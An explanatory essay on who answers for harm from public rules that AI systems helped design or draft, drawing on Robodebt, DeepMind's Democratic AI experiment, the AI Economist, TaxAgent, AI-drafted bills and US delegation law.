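# Who Answers When a Machine-Designed Public Rule Does Harm

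## What a machine-designed public rule is, and what it means to answer for it

A public rule is a general instruction that a government applies to everyone it covers, such as a tax schedule, a benefit formula, a scoring system for scarce housing or a safety regulation. Governments have used computers to apply such rules for decades. More recently, officials, legislators and researchers have also begun to use statistical and AI systems to produce the rules' content. A machine-designed rule is a public rule whose rates, weights, thresholds or wording come largely from such a system. When one of these rules harms people, who has to answer for it depends on which part of the rule the machine supplied and what kind of answer the injured people want.

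### Three ways a computer enters a rule

In the oldest arrangement, people write the rule and a computer applies it. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that billed welfare recipients for debts calculated from averaged annual income, worked this way. Officials chose the averaging method and the computer did the sums. The arrangement is the same when the computer runs a chatbot. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Government Executive, 2026) reports that in 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT whether particular humanities grants fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate, and told it to reply in fewer than 120 characters. People set the criterion and the chatbot only sorted grants by it, though a chatbot leaves far more room for error in the sorting than a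 payroll program does.

Elsewhere, people choose the form of the rule and a statistical system fills in the numbers. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) discusses one example, a machine-learning system that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses in child welfare screening. The system combines administrative records into a risk score. People decide to use a score and what it should predict, but the system derives the weight of each fact about a family from the data.

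An AI system can also propose the rule itself. Most of the research examples concern tax. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model plays tax planner to a simulated population of language models with assigned personas. The planner sets the rate for each bracket, and the simulated workers then change how much they work. Using a model of only 8 billion parameters, the planner came close to the schedules that optimal-tax theory recommends, even in mixed populations for which no ready formula exists. The simulation also reproduced the exploitation of a minority by a majority, and the paper includes a warning that someone could use the method to craft policies favouring select groups. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes a similar planner that raised equality in simulation without much loss of productivity.

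Real legislatures have gone less far. Congressional staff now routinely use Claude and ChatGPT for drafting, but as of August 2026 no bill voted on by either chamber had been found to be entirely AI-written, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026). The US Department of Transportation has turned to AI to draft regulations. In January the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, released a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, prepared with the help of a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The tool searches documents and generates text that complies with the Byrd Rule, which requires every provision of certain fast-track budget bills to affect the budget. The members presumably chose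 what to cut, and the tool helped put the cuts in a form the rule allows.

Most real cases will fall somewhere between a model polishing a rule's wording and a model supplying its substance. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, propose that policymakers disclose more about a model's part as it moves from the first role towards the second, and that a named person answer for each decision it contributed to. Few legislatures require anything of the kind. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that no regulations limit the use of AI in writing laws or require a human drafter. Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, wants to change that in her state with a constitutional amendment to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A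 California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026).

Most of the known scandals involve human-written rules that a computer applied, or scores with weights fitted to data. AI-proposed rules have hardly any record of harm to study, so anyone judging one has to use the older cases as a guide. Some of their lessons apply, because in all of these settings an official relies on output from a system that somebody else built, and many officials trust such output too readily. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) discuss this tendency, called automation bias, in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*.

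Other lessons do not transfer to rules that an AI proposes. When a computer applies a human-written rule, an investigator can check where the program differs from the legal text. An AI-proposed rule has no earlier human text to check it against. In one respect it is easier to inspect than a fitted score, because an official can read a proposed clause or tax table before signing it, while a score's weights may be buried in a model that nobody can read. But the official cannot tell from a tax table why the system chose those rates, which matters in court. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute told the panel covered by Government Executive that judges look for a rational connection between an agency's evidence, its reasoning and its decision, which a "black box" may fail to supply.

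### The parties, and four things people may want from them

Several parties play a part in a machine-designed rule before it harms anyone. The developer is whoever built the system, either the maker of a general model or the vendor or research team that adapted one to the task. The approving official is the civil servant whose signature or recommendation turned the output into a rule or sent it onward. Ministers and legislators have the power to make rules and can delegate some of it. Voters take part when a government puts the rule to a referendum.

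People who demand that one of these parties answer for a rule may want an explanation, someone to blame, a penalty such as dismissal or electoral defeat, or compensation for what they lost. Writers define responsibility differently. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) calls a person responsible if she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or if others may rightly resent, censure or praise her. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Dennis Thompson (2014) separates responsibility, which means having contributed to an outcome, from accountability, which means having to answer or face sanctions for it. Thompson wants the two to match, because sanctioning people who contributed nothing gives nobody a reason to behave better.

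The person who can explain a harmful rule is often not the one who takes the blame, faces a sanction or bears the loss. The Next Web repeats an example of a small drafting error, in which a bill that defines a "state" as one of the 50 states can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Suppose that a congressional staffer took this definition from a chatbot and Congress passed the bill. Perhaps only the staffer can explain where the wording came from. The member who introduced the bill takes the blame, because responsibility for a bill "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot", as Representative Norma Torres put it. There may be no sanction. Reporters for an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found nobody who knew of either chamber formally disciplining a staffer for breaking its AI rules, and residents of Washington DC elect no voting member of Congress, so they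 cannot vote the sponsor out. The families excluded from the programme bear the loss unless Congress later compensates them with taxpayers' money.

### Why a bad rule is worse to untangle than a bad decision

A clerk who misreads a form harms one applicant, who can appeal by pointing to the rule. But if the rule itself is bad, it harms everyone it covers, and their appeals fail because the clerk applied it correctly. The Washington family in the example would lose its case on the plain words of the statute.

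It is also possible that no one broke the law. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that letting AI write legislative material is neither illegal nor against House rules. A legislature may lawfully pass a foolish statute, within constitutional limits, so an inquiry that looks only for illegality may find none even though thousands of people have lost money.

The system may also have worked as its designers intended. Santoro argues that troubling outcomes often come from decisions about which goals to pursue, which data to include and which trade-offs to allow, all made long before anyone reviews an output. A reviewer sees the results but not those choices. Santoro separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration or badly chosen data, from political errors, where nobody with authority settled how to weigh, say, equity against efficiency. The main example is an invented city and software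 vendor, so this is an argument and not a finding. Still, the distinction is useful to an inquiry because developers and approving officials answer for poor calibration, while politicians answer for trade-offs they should have settled.

### Too many hands, or none

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson named the oldest of these difficulties the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson argues that investigators should still look at individuals, and not simply blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. A leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and the gesture tends to end the search for others who were responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

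In a later article, Thompson proposes asking instead whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted under compulsion or in ignorance. The answers depend heavily on how narrowly the investigator describes the outcome. No particular person caused "the harm from the oil spill", for example, but somebody did skip a safety precaution on the well. Ignorance is a weaker excuse than it looks, because some faults are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them. Thompson cites as a warning the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It wrote of a "failure of imagination" and of information that "was not shared", which left later reformers unable to tell whose job needed changing.

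Thompson concedes that even after a careful search, the harm may exceed the sum of the individuals' faults. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, are less willing to concede such a shortfall in principle. They consider such conclusions "too quick" and attribute them mainly to faulty method.

Matthias worries instead that there may be no responsible person to find. On the traditional view, the operator of a machine answers for what it does as long as it performs to specification, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. The operating manual marks the handover of control from manufacturer to operator. This view does not fit learning machines, which change their own rules while running. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not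 have predicted this, and the user had no say in it. Matthias concludes that there is a responsibility gap where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

The argument fits some machine-designed rules much better than others. A risk score that a system keeps retraining on new cases looks much like the lift, but a tax schedule does not, because it stays as the legislature enacted it, whatever the system learned beforehand. Matthias also considers having a human expert check the output, but rejects this for a cancer-diagnosis system because it was built for places with no expert. Governments usually have an expert available and time to ask, so skipping the check is negligence and does not create a responsibility gap.

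However, a human check creates the risk that the person checking will be blamed for a system they had little control over. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses its title phrase for such a person, who absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Her main case is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, concluded from misleading instruments that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but designers had given them a control room that hid the state of the reactor, and managers had tolerated recurring trouble in the pipes.

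A drafting lawyer could end up in the same position, because the attorney who misses a wrong definition in an AI-drafted bill will be the easiest person to name. According to figures in The Next Web, the House Office of Legislative Counsel had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current Congress and received 23,239 requests over 13 months, or roughly 300 per attorney. A person who has advised the office said that fixing AI-drafted bills takes the office longer than writing them from scratch.

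### The case against a new gap

Some philosophers deny that harm caused by AI must create a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, first distinguishes this gap from the problem of many hands. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, for example, several people were at fault, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each bore.

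The chapter then disputes the premise about control. A driver with epilepsy knows that a seizure could come, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at the moment of the crash, yet most people would hold the driver responsible. On this account, responsibility depends on whether a person helped cause the harm, decided freely, and knew or should have known the risk. Someone who adopts an AI system's draft can meet all these conditions. The typical faults of such drafts are now public knowledge and include wrong definitions, false citations and confusion between tax credits and tax deductions.

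*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes one exception, for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Responsibility also requires a free decision, which in government can excuse a junior official who was ordered to use the tool and so did not choose the risk. The person who gave the order did choose it and is responsible instead. The chapter adds that a gap in responsibility might be tolerable even if it existed, since engineers can repair a system without punishing anyone. Repair does not help people who have already lost money, but they can be compensated without anyone finding a culprit. Matthias observes that society can spread the cost of ordinary accidents through taxation and insurance.

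Schmitz and Bryson reach a similar conclusion from the theory of bureaucracy. They compare AI to the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an organisation, a part of its structure that can no more bear blame than its procedures or filing system can. Penalties work on people because people dread losing rank, money or liberty, but an operator can edit or delete anything in a machine that resembles dread. When responsibility seems to disappear into a machine, Schmitz and Bryson call it an "ethics sink" and attribute it to human choices about how to buy, build and install the system. They want every AI system to be under a human official who answers to the public through a chain of others. That official needs real discretion as well as something to lose, since a person with something to lose but no discretion is Elish's crumple zone. The official must also be able to verify the output, which in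 their view does not require understanding the model's inner workings.

An official can check whether a system has correctly marked the disputed points in two documents, as in Schmitz and Bryson's example. A tax schedule is harder to verify, because whether it is correct depends on what one thinks taxes are for. Schmitz and Bryson's argument also concerns AI that neither sets an organisation's goals nor decides between contested policies, and a system that proposes a tax schedule comes close to doing both. Their account can still cover such a system if people settle the aims beforehand and then compare the proposal with real alternatives, which requires more than an official signing the only option on the screen.

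## Finding where the harm entered the rule

Before an inquiry can divide responsibility for a harmful machine-designed rule, it has to find out which step introduced the harm. Suppose a new benefit formula pays nothing to people who are too ill to work. The government may have asked for a formula that rewards work and forgotten about people who can't. The developer may have tested the formula on a simulated population in which nobody was ill. Or a lawyer may have dropped an exemption while drafting the regulation.

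Designing a rule with AI usually involves six stages, although developers often go back and repeat some of them.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Records to ask for | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | The score leaves out something that matters | The formula or prompt that defines success, and the client's instructions | Ministers and officials, or the developer if they gave no instructions |
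| Modelling behaviour | The simulated people differ from the real ones | Training data, and a list of the groups missing from it | Developer |
| Optimising | The search settles on a poor rule or exploits a flaw in the simulation | Code, settings and repeat runs | Developer |
| Testing | The tests skip the conditions in which the rule fails | Test plan, and results for each group | Developer, and the official who accepts the tests |
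| Writing the legal text | The text differs from the design that passed the tests | Prompts, drafts and edits | Officials and drafting lawyers |
| Running the rule | People adapt or conditions change, and nobody amends the rule | Complaints, appeals and monitoring data | The agency, and ministers who can amend the rule |

The fullest records of these stages come from research.

### A scheme designed to win votes

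In one of the best documented experiments, researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained a system to share out money in a way that people would vote for (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*).

Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In every round, one "head" player receives 10 coins, and the three "tail" players each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule determines how much each player gets back. The players earn real money, up to £8 a session.

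The researchers compared their system with three standard schemes. The "strict egalitarian" scheme splits the fund equally. Players who give nothing still get a quarter of it, so contributions fall from round to round. The "libertarian" scheme returns 1.6 times what a player puts in, which encourages people to contribute but leaves the rich player far ahead. The "liberal egalitarian" scheme pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, so giving 2 coins out of 2 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10. Poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this scheme, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat, which kept the fund small.

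The team used data from several thousand earlier games to train neural networks that imitated human players, because letting a learning system practise on live players would have taken too long and cost too much. The networks predicted how many coins each player would contribute next. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much a scheme paid her relative to her endowment, the coins she received each round, so the researchers based the simulated players' votes on this.

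They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program makes choices, receives a score and gradually shifts towards choices that score better. The program divided the fund among the simulated players, and its score was the number of votes it could expect against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which had won a simulated tournament among the alternatives. After 10,000 updates the team froze the program and tested it on new human players. Each group played one game under the AI's scheme and one under another scheme, then voted on which to use in a final game.

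The AI's scheme won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 60.8% against the libertarian and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian. The researchers also trained 61 former players to divide the fund themselves and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The AI's scheme beat theirs with 62.4% of votes according to the published paper, or 63.3% according to the preprint by Koster and colleagues. The human designers had rewarded poorer players too little for giving generously relative to what they had.

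The AI's scheme lost its lead in the two most unequal settings, where the tail players received 4 or 2 coins each. There it took 47.4% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which is not reliably different from an even split.

The winning scheme resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their endowment. Koster and colleagues conclude that people facing this kind of dilemma prefer rules that punish free riders. That may be true of their players, but outside the game some people contribute little because they have no choice.

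### The player who could not contribute

The AI's scheme has no short formula, but the liberal egalitarian scheme does:

payout = 1.6 × C/P × own share contributed

C is the total the four players contribute. A player's share is her contribution divided by her endowment, and P is the sum of the four shares. Suppose the players have endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute 5, 2, 2 and 0. Then C is 9, P is 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.5, and a player who contributes her whole endowment gets 1.6 × 9/2.5 = 5.76 coins.

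| Player | Endowment | Contribution | Share | Liberal egalitarian payout | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.88 | 3.6 |
| Tail 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5.76 | 3.6 |
| Tail 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5.76 | 3.6 |
| Tail 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |

Both schemes pay out 14.4 coins. Under the equal split, the last player also keeps her original 2 coins and finishes with 5.6, while the two who gave everything finish with 3.6 each. If she could have contributed but chose not to, many people would think the liberal egalitarian scheme treats her fairly.

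But suppose she already owed her two coins to a pharmacy. The formula would still give her nothing, because its only inputs are endowments and contributions. For somebody with no coins at all, the share would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so a programmer would have to decide what to pay her, perhaps without noticing that this was a policy decision.

The experiment could not have revealed any of this, because every player had at least two coins in every round and nothing else to spend them on. Anyone who gave nothing had chosen to, so a government cannot infer from the votes how people would want to treat someone who cannot give.

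If a government turned such a scheme into a benefit formula anyway, the official who recommended it would have to explain why it suited people unlike any in the tests. The developer would share the fault if it had sold the scheme as ready for use or failed to disclose that difference. Koster and colleagues did neither, and described their work as "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". Ministers would answer for the result if they knew sick people would get nothing and went ahead without exempting them. Even if the scheme won a vote, that alone would not move the blame from any of these people to the voters.

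### What the score leaves out

The last player's position also depends on the objective. In the DeepMind simulation, a player's chance of voting for the AI's scheme was 1/(1 + e^(−1.4d)), where d is how much more the scheme paid her than its rival over the whole game, in multiples of her endowment. If the two paid her the same, the chance was 50%. If the AI's scheme paid her less by twice her endowment, the chance fell to about 6%, reducing the expected number of votes by 0.44. If it paid her less by ten times her endowment, the chance fell practically to zero, but this reduced the expected number of votes by only another 0.06. Once a player was almost certain to vote no, the objective barely penalized further losses to her.

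Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a vote-seeking system could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They consider the problem less acute in their game, where the poor outnumber the rich. But outnumbering the rich does not help a minority among the poor, such as people who cannot contribute. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protection for minorities to the system's objective, much as constitutions protect minorities from elected majorities.

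Other designers choose a measure of welfare themselves. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a small simulated economy in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. An AI planner sets the income tax rate for each of seven brackets, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. They scored the planner in two ways. One score averaged the workers' wellbeing, with more weight given to poorer workers, and counted wellbeing as rising with income and falling with labour. The other multiplied equality by productivity.

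Multiplying equality by productivity fixes a rate of exchange between them, though it looks neutral. A schedule that cuts equality by 20% and raises productivity by 25% gets the same score as before, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A legislature might well reject that trade. With ten workers, the planner produced different tax schedules for this score and the wellbeing score. The ranking of existing taxes also changed. A schedule from the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal taxes always beat a US-style schedule on the wellbeing score but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also stresses that the AI Economist's advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare. A developer who tells a minister that a system has found the best tax schedule, without naming the measure, is leaving out a choice that affected the result.

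*TaxAgent*, the language-model planner from 2025, shows what can happen to an outcome that the score leaves out. It set taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months and also aimed to maximise equality times productivity. It beat its rivals on that measure, but inflation settled at about 8% a year, while many central banks aim for about 2%. The paper describes this inflation as healthy compared with the volatile prices in an economy without taxes, but acknowledges that Saez's taxes controlled inflation better. If a government had adopted TaxAgent's taxes and savers had lost money, a search for bugs would have found nothing, because the planner's objective did not include stable prices.

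Part of a language model's objective may also be hard to find. The *TaxAgent* paper credits its planner with "an understanding of collective human welfare", which goes beyond the figures in the prompt. Any such understanding comes from the underlying model's training. An investigator who obtains the prompt has the instructions that the officials or the vendor wrote, but not the leanings that the maker trained into the model.

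### Whether the simulated people behave like real ones

Koster and colleagues tested how much the model of human behaviour matters. They trained a second system in the same way, but replaced the imitations of human players with rational players who tried to maximise their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this system paid most of the fund to the poorer majority and neglected the rich player. Rich human players soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off, including the poorer players the system had favoured. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the original scheme.

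An investigator can use this method too. If the harmful feature disappears when the developer reruns the system with more realistic simulated people and changes nothing else, the fault lies in the model of behaviour.

The workers in the AI Economist learned by reinforcement learning, not by imitating real people. They learned alongside the planner, which is difficult because each side keeps changing the conditions the other has to learn. The researchers therefore trained the workers in stages. The workers first learned to earn income without the full cost of labour, then with it, and then under random taxes, so that they could respond to a wide range of rates. The planner began to optimise only after about 30 million steps. When it started too early, the workers' clumsy behaviour gave it misleading signals about which taxes worked.

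The workers found tricks that nobody had programmed. High earners, for example, moved income between years so that more of it fell into low-tax brackets. But the simulation did not allow them to hide income, so a schedule that would provoke widespread tax evasion in a real country would not score any lower for it.

The AI Economist's tax rates are another warning sign. They were above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from both projects, gives them as an example of the implausible results that follow when simulated people don't behave like real ones.

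Better data cannot fully solve the problem, because designing a good rule requires knowing how people would behave under it, and nobody has lived under it yet. Tacchetti and colleagues describe one remedy, in which researchers collect votes from people, train simulated players on them, design a new scheme and try it on more people. After about seven cycles, this produced a scheme more popular than strong human-designed ones. They also warn that participants who know their behaviour will train a rule may try to sway the result. For example, a property company might change its behaviour during a pilot to get a lower rate later. The developer should have anticipated this manipulation, but the company also bears some responsibility.

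A weak result can have causes other than thin training data. Koster and colleagues list 4,809 blocks of training games, of which only 326 used endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and only 322 used 10, 2, 2 and 2. The machine-designed scheme had no lead in either setting, but it won with 10, 8, 8 and 8 coins and with 10, 6, 6 and 6, neither of which appeared in the training data. Their simulations also suggested that the rival liberal egalitarian scheme was already the best possible one at 10, 2, 2 and 2, so the system may have failed to beat it there because no better scheme existed.

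### Checking the search and the tests

A developer can check an optimiser on a problem with a known answer. Zheng and colleagues did this with a simpler economy in which each of 100 workers makes a single decision, and their planner produced almost the same rates as Saez's formula. They also repeated their main experiments from different random starting points. The median distance between tax schedules was 0.15 for runs in the same setting and 0.57 for runs in different settings, so the schedules depended much more on the settings people had chosen than on luck. If a government's tax schedule changed completely on a rerun, the developer would have to explain why it had delivered that particular schedule.

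The limits people place on a search also shape its results. Zheng and colleagues fixed the income brackets and let the planner choose rates only in steps of five percentage points. If families lost money because a bracket began at the wrong income, the planner could not have prevented it.

Some of these choices hardly look like policy. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment with language-model agents in which the order of moves, how the agents communicated and how their decisions were combined changed the outcome, even though their preferences and payoffs stayed the same. The paper recommends that researchers report these features and vary them as a standard check. For a tax simulation, this could mean checking whether the results still support a proposed rate when households decide all at once instead of in turn.

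Language-model planners can leave a written record of their decisions. The planner in *LLM Economist* revises its tax rates in text after each simulated tax year. If the developer keeps the logs, an investigator can read which figures the planner was given and what it proposed. But the reasons it wrote down may not be what produced the rates.

Researchers are extending these methods from taxes to benefits. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a basic income to a simulator called TaxAI, so that a simulated government learns to set the payment and the taxes together. The paper compares economies with and without the payment. "Pairing seeds" means giving both economies the same random events, so that luck is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the policy. An official who receives such a comparison should ask whether the developer controlled for luck, by pairing seeds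 or by another method.

Good average results can hide a failure. An official who saw only the 54.5% in the DeepMind experiment would not learn that the advantage disappeared in the most unequal groups, which might resemble the official's own country. Koster and colleagues published the breakdown. A developer who had such a breakdown but showed the client only the average would be responsible for misleading them. An official who never asked for a breakdown would have failed at a basic part of the job.

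The AI Economist's gains also varied with the size of the economy. The planner beat Saez's taxes by 8% on the wellbeing score with four workers, but by only 2% with ten. A real tax covers millions of people, and Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy.

In the United States, public comment usually gives a proposed regulation one more test. Agencies already use AI to sort these comments. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told the panel covered by Government Executive that officials could just as easily use AI to delete every comment that mentions race or gender. If they did, the instruction to the system would be the evidence, and whoever gave it would be responsible for the missing objections.

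### From a design to a law

Tacchetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this research was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that its designs were not ready for deployment. Since then, government agencies have taken up AI for drafting rather than for optimising taxes or benefits.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported on the US Department of Transportation's plan to write regulations with Google's Gemini. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, a presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter typed in a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text of the rule.

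According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, and said, "We want good enough." He wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. If a rule from this process later contributed to a train crash, those notes could matter more than anything Gemini wrote, because they record who chose speed over quality. The department had also lost more than 100 attorneys since January 2025. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the same tension across the administration, which is cutting staff while trying to rescind and rewrite more regulations. Two senior technology officials told ProPublica that they doubted the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called it a marketing exercise.

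Drafting can also change a design that worked well in simulation. The AI Economist hands tax revenue back in equal payments. A legislature copying this would have to write the payment into law as a grant, a tax credit or something else. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes Wade Ballou, who headed the House of Representatives' drafting office until 2024, as warning that AI will miss such distinctions. A $1,000 grant is worth $1,000 to everyone who receives it, but a $1,000 deduction from taxable income saves $370 for someone who pays a 37% rate and nothing for someone who owes no tax. If a chatbot wrote "deduction" where the developer had tested a grant, the poorest families would lose the money even though the optimiser had worked correctly.

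Congress once had a procedure that made such mistakes easier to trace. TaxProf Blog describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices before writing any text. The House tax committee moved away from this in the mid-1990s, when it began to require legislative language before its members debated a bill. AI takes the change further by letting a congressional office turn a one-line idea into a full bill. An investigator may then find that nobody chose between a grant and a deduction. Attorneys in the House drafting office might notice the omission, but their average experience has fallen by 22% since the 116th Congress (2019–2021), according to Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*.

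### After the rule takes effect

A rule that suits the economy when it passes can become harmful later. The AI Economist's planner could set new rates every simulated year, but a tax law stays in force until a legislature amends it. If taxpayers find a way around the law in its second year, the tested design no longer matches how the tax works in practice.

A rule may also harm people it doesn't apply to. In one of the AI Economist's simulations, a higher tax rate in the second-highest bracket reduced the incomes of the two least skilled workers, who earned far too little to pay it. The most skilled worker, who did pay it, bought less wood and stone, so prices fell and the two workers, who sold those materials, earned less. A tax agency that monitored only the people in the higher bracket would miss this. The developer should have told the agency about any such effects its simulation showed,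 and the agency is responsible for watching for them once the rule is in force. Once complaints reveal the harm, any official or minister who has the power to fix the rule but leaves it alone has made a new choice, whatever happened during the design.

### Error, wrong objective or accepted trade-off

Santoro's distinction between administrative and political errors helps here, but it leaves out harm that politicians knowingly accept. A minister who never thought about people too ill to work must answer for something different from one who decided to exclude them.

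An error is a departure from what the people in charge wanted. If officials meant to exempt people without money, but the agency's database listed the last player in the game as having two coins when she had none, her zero payout was an error. Correcting the database would remove the harm. The agency or the developer answers for the error, depending on who made it and who should have caught it.

When the objective is wrong, fixing every bug won't remove the harm. To test for this, an investigator can ask the developer to include the harm in the score and run the system again. If *TaxAgent* chose different taxes once its score included inflation, the original score would explain the result. Whoever set or approved that score is then responsible, and that may be the developer if the government never said what it wanted.

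A trade-off counts as accepted only if someone with the authority to decide knew about the harm and judged it worth the benefit. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, Koster and colleagues built their system without a memory, partly so that people could understand its scheme and partly to prevent it from tracking individual players. As a result, someone who contributed generously for nine rounds but could give nothing in the tenth would get almost nothing back in that round, whereas a human designer could have taken her record into account. The researchers explained their reasons in the paper. Ministers who read the explanation and adopted the scheme would be accepting the same trade-off and would have to defend it.

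People can have an interest in mislabelling the cause of a harm. A minister may prefer to call an unpopular trade-off a computer error, and a developer may describe a bug as a trade-off. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could use a future version of their system to increase inequality and use its results to conceal that decision. Dated documents are the best protection, because a justification written after the complaints arrived is not evidence that anyone weighed the harm beforehand.

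Some results need a closer look before anyone can classify them. If a country adopted the AI Economist's rates of up to 80% on low incomes, an inquiry would first have to check whether real workers respond to such taxes as the simulated ones did. If they do not, the developer's model was wrong. If they do, but the legislature would have rejected the rates had it understood them, the objective left out something the legislature cared about. If the legislature understood exactly who would pay 80% and passed the schedule anyway, its members are responsible for the harm.

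## Checking whether the power to make the rule was lawfully delegated

Once an inquiry has identified which step introduced the harm, it should check whether the people who took that step had the legal power to do so. Legislatures delegate much of their rule-making power to ministers and agencies, who in turn rely on staff, contractors and AI systems. The basic principle of delegation law is that a body with the power to make rules must use it itself unless the law allows it to delegate, and even then it remains answerable for what its delegates do.

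Suppose a statute lets a housing minister decide how many points applicants for public housing get for overcrowding, illness and time on the waiting list. The minister hires a company, the company's AI system works out the points, and the minister signs the result. A reviewer can test this arrangement with four questions:

1. Did a statute allow the minister to pass the power on? Courts readily assume that ministers may rely on their own civil servants, but not that they may hand decisions to outsiders.
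2. Who received the power? The company may have interests of its own, such as a contract with a large landlord.
3. What limits applied? If the statute tells the minister to house the people in greatest need, a system that gives extra points for paying rent on time may go beyond it.
4. Who kept the final decision? A minister who could have rejected the points was taking advice. A minister who had to accept them gave the power away.

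A wrong answer to any of these can make the scheme unlawful, even if the points themselves are sensible.

### What Congress can hand over, and to whom

In the United States, Congress may let an agency make rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Supreme Court adopted this test in 1928, in a case about tariffs, and has applied it leniently. In 1935 it struck down two statutes for failing the test, and it has struck down none on that ground since.

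The US Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the test to a charge that works much like a tax. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The rate changes every quarter, and Congress never set a maximum. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that this left the FCC free to raise as much money as it liked. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, the FCC replied that the statute lists six principles for the subsidies, specifies who must pay and identifies what the money is for. The Court ruled six to three for the FCC and declined to require a numerical limit.

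The test still imposes some limits. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* explains that Congress must make clear "the general policy that the agency must pursue" and the boundaries of its power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency obeyed. How much discretion Congress may leave to an agency also depends on how much power Congress delegates. An agency could probably use an AI system to help set a charge like the FCC's. But a statute that told an agency only to "adopt the fairest income tax" would be vulnerable to challenge whether a person or a machine chose the rates.

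Congress has less freedom to give power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners fix hours and wages for the rest. A mine owner who refused to comply faced a prohibitive tax. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because these producers, unlike public officials, could not be presumed disinterested when they made rules for their own competitors. *A modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017) notes that the Court based this part of its decision on due process (the law's unfairness to the people who had to obey it) and not on the separation of powers.

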